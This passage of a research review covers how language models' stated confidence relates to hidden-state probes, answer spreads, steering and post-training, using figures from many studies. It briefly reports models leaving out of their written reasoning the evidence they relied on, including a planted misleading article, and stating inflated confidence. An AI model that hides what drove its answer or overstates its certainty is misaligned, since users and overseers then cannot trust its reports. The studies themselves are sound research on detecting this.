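The GLM results are harder to attribute to relabelling, which can't improve a ranking much. The probe's AUROC was 0.783 against 0.691 for GLM-4.5-Air, and 0.768 against 0.669 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Part of that lead could have come from the text the probes read, since the reasoning sometimes contained a draft of the answer or the probability. Without those cases, the lead for GLM-4.5-Air was 0.110, with a 95% interval from 0.069 to 0.149. For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, and the interval just included zero. Training on forecasts may have taught the Eternis model to include in its stated figures information that takes a probe to extract from GLM-4.5-Air, but this is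 a guess because the models differ in so many ways.

Sarfati and colleagues included the missing comparison in a test on mathematics. They trained probes on the hidden state just before the final answer, using 3,999 problems from a standard collection, and tested them on 580 answers to harder competition problems. They used two models, the ordinary Qwen3-8B and a copy they had trained with the method of Ma, Wen and colleagues, which rewards accuracy and calibration separately.

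| Model | AUROC: probe | AUROC: best alternative | ECE: probe | ECE: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Calibration-trained copy | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

The probe's AUROC was compared with that of the reply's token probabilities. Its ECE was compared with that of the best alternative, which was recalibrated token probabilities for the ordinary model and recalibrated stated confidence for the trained copy. The recalibrated stated confidence was better calibrated than the probe, by 0.018 if we subtract the two errors or by 0.040 according to the difference printed in the same table, but the probe was still clearly better at ranking. The ordinary model wrote no confidence figures in this test, so the probe's large improvement in ECE on that model is not an improvement over stated confidence.

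In these comparisons, the probes discriminate better on maths and for at least one of the GLM models. Their better calibration is weaker evidence about what the model encodes, because a conversion table can match or beat it where someone has tried one.

### Forced answers and the spread before reasoning

The forecasting study also measured an answer spread that exists before the model reasons. Sarfati and colleagues gave the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B an empty reasoning section after the prompt and opened the answer field, so the model had to answer at once. The forced answer matched the most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 56–64% of questions from two sets of Al Jazeera news. Average stated confidence per question was similar with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90 on the test set). Reasoning raised accuracy on the test set by only 1.9 percentage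 points.

Reasoning increased the probability of the leading candidate for two-thirds of the questions. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning only 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time. A narrower spread after reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model's answer is correct.

The researchers used the forced spread to sort questions. They took the eight most probable answers, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

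$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{8} p_i \ln p_i$$

H is 0 when one answer has all the weight, 0.69 when two answers share it equally, and about 2.1 when all eight are equally likely. They then divided the test questions into thirds:

| Forced spread | Right when forced | Right after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (H near 0) | 54% | 56% |
| Medium | 35% | 39% |
| Wide | 9% | 13% |

The spread separates easy questions from hard ones very well, but its probabilities are badly overconfident. When the entropy is near 0, one answer has almost all the weight, yet that answer is right only about half the time. The model's stated confidence also ranked questions usefully but on a bad scale.

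A small classifier used the entropy and three related measures to decide when the model could skip its reasoning. This cut the number of generated tokens by 30–47% and kept accuracy within about one percentage point. A version based on stated confidence did worse, apparently because stated confidence tracks how hard a question is, not whether reasoning would change the answer. The questions with a wide spread over possible answers mostly lack the needed evidence in their articles, so Sarfati and colleagues suggest retrieving more evidence for them, though they did not test this.

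In another experiment on the 8B model, the researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompt. The stated probability moved by more than five percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of these, the written reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated runs of the same prompt. A correctness probe moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107 cases. The researchers call the probe a lie detector, which overstates the result. Each figure was an average of three replies, so some of the five-point moves were probably noise. And since the probe agreed with the stated probability, it revealed an omission in the reasoning rather than a false confidence figure. The model disclosed its use of evidence more often when the researchers planted it. When they inserted a misleading article, the model adopted and cited the article's claims on 81% of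 questions, and adopted them without mentioning them on 2.5%.

### Knowledge that the answers don't show

The forced spread comes from the model's output probabilities, so a correctness probe earns its place only if hidden states contain something more. The boldest claim that they do comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranks possible answers. For each question, they form every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and calculate the fraction of pairs in which a given score puts the right answer higher:

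$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the right answer scored higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If a probe on hidden states gives a higher K than any score based on output probabilities, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

The study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When no sample contained the correct answer, it was added to the list. A linear probe was compared with three other scores: the probability of the answer's tokens, a version of that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model judged the answer. The probe beat all three on every model and every type of question. Its K was higher than the best competitor's by 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, an average of 40%. The gap was 12.5% for the larger Qwen3-32B, in a test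 with 200 samples per question.

One of their examples asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The list had two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Token probability ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, the "True" method five, and the probe all eight.

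This example also shows how hidden knowledge differs from a good confidence figure. The probe's readings were 0.465 for "Volvo Buses", 0.080 for "Volvo" and 0.065 for "BMW Group". The probe ordered the answers perfectly, but a reader who took 8% as the chance that "Volvo" was right would be badly misled. Confidence reports have to be comparable across questions, and K only compares answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a score can do well in one setting and poorly in the other.

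The practical benefit was also much smaller than 40%. When the model gave its most probable next token at each step, it was right on 21.2% of questions on average. Choosing the most frequent answer in 1,000 samples raised this to 22.0%, and choosing the answer with the highest probe reading raised it to 23.7%. Choosing by probe reading would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. On about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated the correct answer.

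Their definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible score based on the output, but they tested three, one at a time. Combining these scores, or adding agreement among the samples, might have narrowed the gap. The reported gaps could also be too small, since a better probe might recover more.

### What hidden states add to a strong baseline

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built the kind of combined baseline that the hidden-knowledge study lacked. For each reply, they gathered the answer, its length and format, its full text or the chosen option, the prompt, and a group of signals that included token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples. They fitted a separate error predictor to each kind of information, then a model that combined the predictions. Finally, they added the prediction of a probe on hidden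 states and measured how much the AUROC rose.

This test used two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two cybersecurity tasks. In one task, the model had to recall catalogue numbers for attack techniques and software weaknesses, and a reply counted as an error if it contained a number that doesn't exist. The other task consisted of multiple-choice questions.

| Task and model | Outputs only | Hidden state only | Both | Gain | Share of remaining gap closed |
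|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue numbers, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Catalogue numbers, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |
| Multiple choice, Llama, full reply in baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 | 17% |

The probes looked strongest on catalogue numbers, with an AUROC above 0.91, but they added the least there. A predictor given only the number Qwen had written already scored 0.9826, partly because the same numbers could appear in both the training and test data. Such a predictor can memorize which numbers are fake, which leaves little for the hidden state to improve.

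The final column, calculated from the others, divides each gain by the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1. The results look much more alike on this scale, with hidden states closing roughly a sixth of the gap in most settings. The gains on catalogue numbers are therefore very small mainly because the baseline was already close to 1.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline and the kind of probe. Llama tended to explain its choices, and once the baseline included the explanations, the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. The baseline represented text by counting words and fragments of words, so a better method of analyzing the same text might reduce the gain further. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, a small neural network gained only 0.0045, which was not distinguishable from zero, while simpler linear probes gained 0.025 to 0.029. Still, Li and colleagues found positive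 gains in all four main comparisons, against a baseline that included a measure of the answer spread. This is fairly good evidence that hidden states contain information about errors beyond what the spread provides.

### Probes on another model's hidden states

Information in a hidden state that predicts errors may be about the question rather than the model. A question about an obscure village is hard for most models, and any of them might encode that the village is obscure. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Masked by Consensus* by probing other models' hidden states, as Zur and colleagues had done for answer spreads.

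They used three models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. To predict whether Llama would answer correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's hidden state at the end of the question and others on the hidden states of Qwen, Gemma and an embedding model. An embedding model turns text into numbers but doesn't generate answers. If Llama's hidden state contains information about its own success that the other models' hidden states lack, the probe on Llama should predict more accurately than the others.

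On complete test sets, models' own probes mostly did no better than outside probes. Across three collections of factual questions, Gemma's own probes beat the best outside probe by about 0.02 in AUROC, but Llama's and Qwen's had no advantage. On two collections of maths problems, no model's own probes had an advantage.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the models were too similar for this test. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on 72–83% of the questions, so a probe that detects Gemma's success also predicts Llama's most of the time. They kept the same probes but scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, each model's own probe did better in all nine factual comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.034. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, as we might expect if it depends on what the model retrieves from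 memory. Maths still showed no consistent advantage, and the difficulty there may lie in the problem itself.

These differences are statistically significant but small, and the scores behind them are low. Judging from the published figures, on trivia questions where the models disagreed, Gemma's own probe had an AUROC of about 0.53, averaged over layers, and the best outside probe had about 0.50, which is chance. The test also disadvantages the outside probe, because anything it has learned from the other model's success misleads it when the two models disagree. The results are good evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model's memory, but they don't suggest that a monitor would gain much from it. On an ordinary mix of questions, another model's hidden states did nearly as well.

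Much of what these probes detect may be the topic of the question. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, a substantial part of the predictive performance remained on the factual collections and on one of the two maths collections. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues likewise argue that linear probes on single layers tend to learn patterns in the wording, and they propose tracking how the hidden state changes from layer to layer instead. A probe that recognises hard topics is still useful to someone who only wants to know which answers to check, but it is weaker evidence that the model estimates its own reliability.

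### Errors that look like memory

A correctness probe may be almost unable to detect some errors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish errors caused by a lack of knowledge from those caused by a strong but misleading association. For example, a model may guess that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland because it has barely encountered her name. It may also complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has often seen his name near that word, using the same association that would correctly complete a sentence about where he studied.

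To sort errors into these groups, they blocked the model from passing information from the person's name to later words and measured how much its predictions changed. They called an error *associated*, meaning that it depended heavily on the name, if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. They called all other errors *unassociated*. Of LLaMA-3-8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated.

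Methods for detecting errors, including ones based on hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on the unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on the associated ones, which ranges from no better than chance to mediocre. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

Some of this overlap follows from how the researchers defined an associated error. They counted an error as associated if the model relied on the name at least as much as it does in a typical correct answer, so these errors were likely to resemble correct answers internally. They acknowledge this and report that the similarity also appears in measurements they had not used for sorting, such as the strength of the name's representation. The finding is therefore more than a product of the labels, though the exact size of the overlap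 depends on the threshold they chose.

A single score for all errors can hide this failure. The AUROC against all errors is the average of the scores for the two groups, weighted by their sizes. A probe with 0.60 on the 16% of errors that are associated and 0.90 on the other 84% would have an overall AUROC of 0.85. The mix of errors also changes with how well known the subject is. Among the third of names with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the third with the most views, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up nearly 30% of all errors. People probably ask about well-known subjects more often than obscure ones, so a test full of obscure names would make a probe look more reliable than users would find it.

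The answer spread may fail on the same questions. If an association is strong enough to resemble recall, the model is likely to give the same wrong answer each time, as with the conspiracy theories in Yona and colleagues' thought experiment. A correctness probe can give such answers a lower score only if their hidden states differ from those of correctly recalled answers, and this evidence suggests that the difference is often small.

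The Volvo example suggests the opposite, since the association between B58 and BMW did not mislead the probe. But that probe ranked the proposed answers using a hidden state for each. A confidence report requires judging a single answer on its own, which may be harder than comparing a right answer with a wrong one to the same question.

### Using a probe on new questions

A correctness probe depends on the questions that trained it. Suppose that the bridge probe, fitted where the model was right 60% of the time, moves to harder questions where it is right 30% of the time. If hidden states still separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, the 0.55 in the earlier calculation stays the same but the overall odds fall from 1.5 to 0.43. The hidden state that used to mean 45% should now mean 19%:

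$$0.55 \times 0.43 \approx 0.23, \qquad \frac{0.23}{1 + 0.23} \approx 0.19$$

The old probe will still output 45%. Its ranking, and therefore its AUROC, would be unaffected, so calibration can get worse on new material even when discrimination does not. This may partly explain why the Eternis probe's ECE rose from 0.044 on familiar questions to 0.140 on Al Jazeera news. An analyst could correct this kind of error by grading a modest sample of answers to the new questions and adjusting only the constant b.

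That repair fails if right and wrong answers differ in other ways on the new task. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes generalised between tasks that need similar skills but not to all tasks, which counts against a single truth feature that every question activates. Li and colleagues report that, in the same experiments, hidden states generalised only a little better than a baseline built from the model's output scores. The maths probes in the forecasting study fit the pattern of generalising between similar tasks, because they transferred from one collection of problems to harder competition problems that need much the same skill.

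The amount of marking needed therefore depends on how much the new questions differ from the old ones. Harder questions of a familiar kind may need only a new constant. Questions that test a different skill may need a new probe and thousands of newly marked answers. Nobody can mark answers to open questions about the future until the events have happened.

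## Why stated confidence departs from internal signals

Most people who use a language model can't see its hidden states and don't have answers labeled correct or incorrect to train a probe on. They see only the number or phrase the model writes to express its confidence, which can differ greatly from anything researchers measure inside the model.

### How large the gap is

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between stated and internal confidence in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the probability the model gave to the chosen option, which is that option's share of the answer spread when the answer is a single token. On two free-form tasks, they used semantic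 entropy instead of this probability.

They measured the rating's calibration and, separately, compared the rating with the internal probability in two ways. Association is whether the two numbers rise and fall together across answers, and size agreement is whether they are close.

The two measures were weakly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.135 across individual answers. The correlation between whole-task averages was higher, at 0.48, but much of that came from post-trained models having higher values than base models on both measures. Among post-trained models alone, the correlation between averages was about zero.

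Stated confidence scores can rank answers usefully and still be miscalibrated, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model's internal probabilities for three answers are 50%, 70% and 90%, and are well calibrated. If the model writes 8, 9 and 10 out of 10, it overstates its confidence each time but keeps the order. If it writes 9 every time, the scores no longer rank the answers.

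In Zhang and colleagues' data, models with more varied ratings showed a stronger association between those ratings and their internal probabilities, but also a larger gap between the two. A small test with GPT-4.1-nano shows how a ranking can help. The model answered each question 16 times. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated score raised this to 78.3%.

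### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the origin of the gap in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used maths problems, trivia, general knowledge and questions about common misconceptions. One prompt asked only for a solution, another asked the model to rate its chance of success without attempting the problem, and a joint prompt asked for both.

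They fitted one linear probe to predict the model's accuracy, measured as the fraction of 50 sampled answers that were right, and another to predict its stated confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions (test R²), and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The *cosine similarity* of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that poor stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

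If the model produced its stated confidence by rescaling the quantity that the accuracy probe measures, the two directions would probably be clearly aligned. The near-zero similarity counts against this simplest link. But almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space this large. Each hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

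Perpendicular probes can also give closely related readings. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, x and y, which vary independently with variances of 9 and 1. One probe reads x + y and the other reads x − y. Their weights, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are exactly perpendicular, but the correlation between their readings is

$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(x) - \operatorname{var}(y)}{\operatorname{var}(x) + \operatorname{var}(y)} = \frac{9 - 1}{9 + 1} = 0.8$$

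Because comparing single directions was not enough, Miao and Ungar extracted ten directions for accuracy and ten for confidence and compared the sets. The confidence probe kept 96–99% of its R² when they removed all ten accuracy directions from the hidden states, and the accuracy probe kept 72–96% when they removed the ten confidence directions. The most similar combinations from the two sets had correlations of up to 0.40. This is much better evidence than the cosine between single directions, and it suggests that the two quantities are weakly related and mostly separate.

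The model's internal directions for confidence and accuracy seemed less aligned when it had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar computed each direction as a difference between average hidden states, such as the average for high-confidence cases minus the average for low-confidence cases. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 with the rating-only prompt but fell to −0.63 with the joint prompt. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model's effort on hard problems inflates its confidence.

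That explanation is doubtful. Their joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they report using hidden states from the end of the prompt. The reversal therefore seems to appear before the model has written any reasoning, so it may come from the instruction to do both tasks.

### Steering as a test of the diagnosis

To test whether the confidence direction affects what the model writes, Miao and Ungar collected ratings under 11 versions of the prompt, some of which urged caution. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state in low-confidence runs from the average in high-confidence runs, then averaged the differences over questions. Adding this vector to the hidden states while Mistral-7B rated itself on maths problems raised its average stated confidence from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. A vector built from maths problems also shifted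 stated confidence on the other subjects, though the effects on Qwen were small.

They then combined steering with the accuracy probe. For each maths problem, the probe estimated the model's chance of being right, and they chose the steering strength that should make the model write that figure.

| Model | ECE of stated confidence, no steering | ECE of stated confidence, with steering |
|---|---|---|
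| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These results show that the hidden states contain enough information for a much better confidence report, and that researchers can make the model write it. They are weaker evidence that the model has its own estimate and fails to report it. The estimate came from a probe fitted to graded answers, and similar steering could have made the model write almost any number. The probe's estimate, printed beside the answer, would probably have been about as well calibrated. Miao and Ungar also used isotonic regression to correct the probe's scale but not the confidence figures the model gave without steering, so this correction may account for part of the gain.

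### Confidence as commitment

Stated confidence may mainly measure something other than accuracy. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, using a design borrowed from animal experiments. A model first answers a question and rates its confidence, without being told that another task will follow. It is then shown its answer again and either commits to giving it to an imaginary user or abstains by replying "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the rating predicted this decision with how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

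He tested four models without reasoning on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In all eight combinations of model and question set, ratings on a ten-step verbal scale predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher. After temperature scaling, the probabilities of the answer options usually predicted the decision and correctness about equally well, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings did.

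A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were an honest estimate of accuracy. Suppose a model states 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% equally often, is perfectly calibrated, and abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%. Its stated confidence predicts whether it abstains with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.67, because some answers with 90% confidence are wrong and some with 60% confidence are right.

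Kumaran therefore removed from the ratings everything that a linear relation with the option probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). It should have predicted neither if the ratings were just a noisy version of the same evidence. When he instead removed the ratings' contribution from the option probabilities, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63).

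In multiple-choice questions, the option probabilities are the model's answer spread at an adjusted temperature. The leftover part of stated confidence, which is unrelated to the truth, therefore also has no linear relationship to the spread. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a compatible result in four models. Stated confidence was worse than calibrated token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it added information about when the model would abstain.

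The gap between predicting decisions and predicting correctness also appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning models and question sets, with a median of 0.16. The evidence for these models is less complete, because the probability of the final answer token is a poor measure of a reasoning model's uncertainty. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than that probability did in four of the seven combinations where both were available.

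Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered and before it was told that it could abstain. The probes predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, and whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. Even a model that abstained only to avoid wrong answers could show this gap, because the decision is the model's own output, whereas correctness depends on facts the model may lack. A steering experiment is more informative. It used only the part of the stated-confidence direction not shared with the direction for option probabilities. Pushing the hidden states towards low confidence made Gemma abstain more often, so this part of the signal affects behaviour.

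Kumaran interprets what the ratings and the decisions share as "commitment". General caution about certain topics could also lower a model's rating and make it abstain, even when its answers on those topics are no worse than usual.

### Components that raise the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. When a model gave a wrong answer, they replaced only that answer with the right one and compared how strongly the model favoured high confidence scores (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30) before and after the swap. They concentrated on cases where the swap sharply reduced this preference, meaning the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the right one.

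Most of the effect came from a small set of connections, mainly in the middle and later layers. Keeping fewer than 0.6% of all connections reproduced roughly 70% or more of the effect, and cutting those connections removed about three-quarters of the preference for high numbers. Mostly the same components appeared across three sets of questions. They responded to the answer in the transcript, largely regardless of whether it was right.

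Steering the ten most important components lowered Llama's ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.570 to 0.063. Stronger steering reduced it further to 0.020, but the Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. The extra steering probably made the ratings more alike, which improves the match with average accuracy but leaves less information about which answers are right. On a broad multiple-choice test, steering reduced the ECE of the two models by only about 33% and 57%.

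### How the question is put

The measured gap between stated confidence and internal signals depends on the prompt, including the prompt used to measure the internal signal. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected answers and stated confidence from five post-trained models on four sets of questions. They kept the answers and stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before each answer when calculating its token probability.

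| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| The original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability under one prompt and worse under the other. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed which measure was better by more than sampling error could explain. Most of the shift came from instructions to give only a short guess. This is probably because chat models tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a one-word reply has a low probability even if the model nearly always gives that answer. Grouping sampled replies by meaning, as in an answer spread, would avoid this problem.

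Stated confidence also depended on wording. Kim and Kang put prewritten answers in the model's reply and had it write only the probability. On trivia questions, the model gave the standard form of a correct answer 11 percentage points more confidence than another accepted form, but it gave correct answers only about 6 points more than plausible wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues found that criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks in the prompt all increased the model's stated confidence and weakened its relation to internal probabilities. Asking the model to report its final-layer probabilities did not help.

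Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put the same multiple-choice answer in either the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. Six models stated 18 percentage points more confidence on average when the answer was in their own turn. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points. The researchers tested every option, including ones the model might never have chosen, so an answer's position in the transcript was enough to raise stated confidence.

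The models' stated confidence levels for the four options were also inconsistent with one another. Only one option could be right, so the four levels should have added up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was 198% to 315% when the answers appeared in the model's turn, and 135% to 243% when they appeared in the user's turn.

### What "fairly sure" means

Many replies express confidence with a phrase, such as "I think", instead of a number. If each model used these phrases consistently, an analyst could still work out how much confidence a phrase expresses for a given model. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each sentence containing a hedge, they sampled more replies and measured the share that did not contradict the sentence. The average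 share for a phrase is its meaning in terms of the model's own answer spread.

Within one dataset, these meanings were fairly stable. For GPT-5, a phrase's average confidence differed from the confidence behind a new sentence by 11 percentage points. When the researchers applied the averages from one dataset to another, the error rose to 26 points. So the same model can use the same phrase for quite different levels of agreement on easy trivia and on hard science questions.

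The average confidence behind different phrases also fell in a narrow band, although the confidence behind individual sentences ranged from near 0 to 1. Most models seemed to rank the phrases consistently across datasets, often because the researchers had counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Without that category, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B. For many models, a reader can learn something from whether a reply contains a hedge, but much less from the choice between "probably" and "fairly sure".

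### What post-training changes

Post-training could raise stated confidence in two ways. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models, which score replies during training, often favour confident replies whether or not they are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out that when developers reward only correct answers, nothing corrects the stated confidence. A right answer earns the same reward whether the model states 55% or 99% confidence.

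Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of six models on a broad multiple-choice test. They also tested the post-trained versions without the usual chat format. These are the average calibration errors across the six models:

| Version and prompt | ECE of option probabilities | ECE of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Post-trained model, plain prompt | 0.19 | 0.55 |
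| Post-trained model, chat format | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The models rated all four options, three of which were wrong, so habitually writing high numbers produces a larger error here than if they had rated only their chosen answers. Even so, post-training made both measures worse, and the chat format made them slightly worse still. Zhang and colleagues also found that stated confidence was less well calibrated in post-trained models, with an average ECE of 0.287 compared with 0.191 for base models.

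The base models' stated percentages were already poor, although their option probabilities were well calibrated. This is probably because pretraining teaches a base model to predict the numbers people write in confidence statements, and those numbers describe the writers' confidence, not the model's accuracy.

Post-training also distorts the internal signal itself. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured token probabilities on 22,267 factual queries and found that expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.262 in the post-trained version. A post-trained model that reported these probabilities exactly would still be overconfident. In models that reason before answering, *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that the training method affects where in the chain of thought token-level confidence is informative. After reinforcement learning,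 the signal was weak early on but useful for filtering completed chains, whereas after supervised fine-tuning it was useful during the reasoning.

### Which explanation fits the evidence

One explanation is that the model has a good internal estimate but fails to put it into words accurately. The base models' option probabilities were well calibrated on the same questions where their stated percentages were not, which supports part of this explanation. The accuracy probe results also support it. But these results show only that the model contains better information than it states, which would also be true if the stated number measured something else.

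Kumaran's analysis helps to distinguish whether stated confidence is a blurred copy of the internal estimate or a measure of something else. In a blurred copy, the part unrelated to the internal estimate would be noise, but that part predicted whether the model would stand by its answer. Stated confidence also varies with how a correct answer is written and whose turn it appears in, and a blurred copy shouldn't depend much on either. These findings favour the view that stated confidence at least partly measures something else. They don't rule out some loss as well, since stated confidence usually retains some information about correctness. That loss is not inevitable, because in the news-forecasting study the Eternis model's stated figures ranked answers as well as a probe did.

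The remaining explanation, that post-training rewards sounding sure, accounts best for how high stated confidence is. It can't be the whole cause, because base models state their confidence badly too. It also doesn't explain why stated confidence is only weakly associated with internal probabilities, since Zhang and colleagues found that the association was no stronger in base models than in post-trained ones. Miao and Ungar used a steering vector from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to lower the post-trained version's average stated confidence from 88% to 11%. Post-training may therefore have mostly raised the confidence that an existing mechanism in the base model produces.

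To learn whether the link to commitment is there from the start or develops with training on rewards, researchers would need to compare successive versions of one model, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues propose such a comparison for the components they found. Researchers could run Kumaran's two-stage test on each version. For reasoning models, the test should also use the spread of answers across repeated runs.

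## Ways to put the internal spread into words

To bring a model's written confidence closer to an internal signal, researchers can change the prompt or train the model further. Steering can also produce a chosen figure, but it needs special software for every reply. The methods differ most in their *target*, the quantity that the written confidence should match. If the model in the bridge example answers 1932, there are four main candidates:

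| Target | What researchers need | Value if the bridge opened in 1932 | Value if it opened in 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's samples that agree with the reply | Repeated samples | 60% | 60% |
| Reading of a correctness probe | Hidden states, and marked answers to other questions | 45% | 45% |
| Share of the model's samples that are right | Repeated samples and the right answer | 60% | 24% |
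| Whether this reply is right | The right answer | 100% | 0% |

The last two values depend on the true date, so a model that doesn't know the date can't match them on a single question, but training on many questions averages them out. If similar replies are right 45% of the time, the marks in the last row average 45%, and a well-trained model would report 45%. Training on the first target makes the report faithful to the answer spread, while training on marked answers moves it towards accuracy.

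### Summaries of the whole spread

A reply that describes the entire spread, such as "Probably 1932 (about 60%), but possibly 1933 (about 24%) or another year", is harder to check than a single percentage, because a sentence has to be compared with a collection of sampled answers. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *SelfReflect*, a paper presented at ICLR 2026, developed a measure for this. They reasoned that a perfect summary should be exactly as useful for predicting the model's next answer as the samples themselves. The measure has four steps:

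1. Sample 50 answers from the model, and obtain a summary from it.
2. Sample another answer and blank out one word.
3. Have a second model, the judge, fill in the blank twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. Each time, record the probability it gives to every possible word.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and average it over many words, answers and questions. Lower is better.

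Suppose the blank is the year the bridge opened, and the judge takes every figure literally. After reading the 50 answers, it assigns a probability of 60% to 1932 and 24% to 1933. After reading "I'm 95% sure it was 1932", it assigns 95% to 1932. If all wrong words count as equally wrong, the distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions match, which is 0.35. A summary that gave 60% for 1932 but didn't mention 1933 would still have a distance of up to 0.24, because the judge would have no reason to favour 1933 over other years.

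The measure detects fairly small faults. Kirchhof and colleagues compared good summaries with ones that were correct but left out some possibilities or details. Their measure scored the good summary higher 93% of the time, while a language model that rated the summaries directly did so only 47% of the time. The measure also agreed with what most human raters preferred almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

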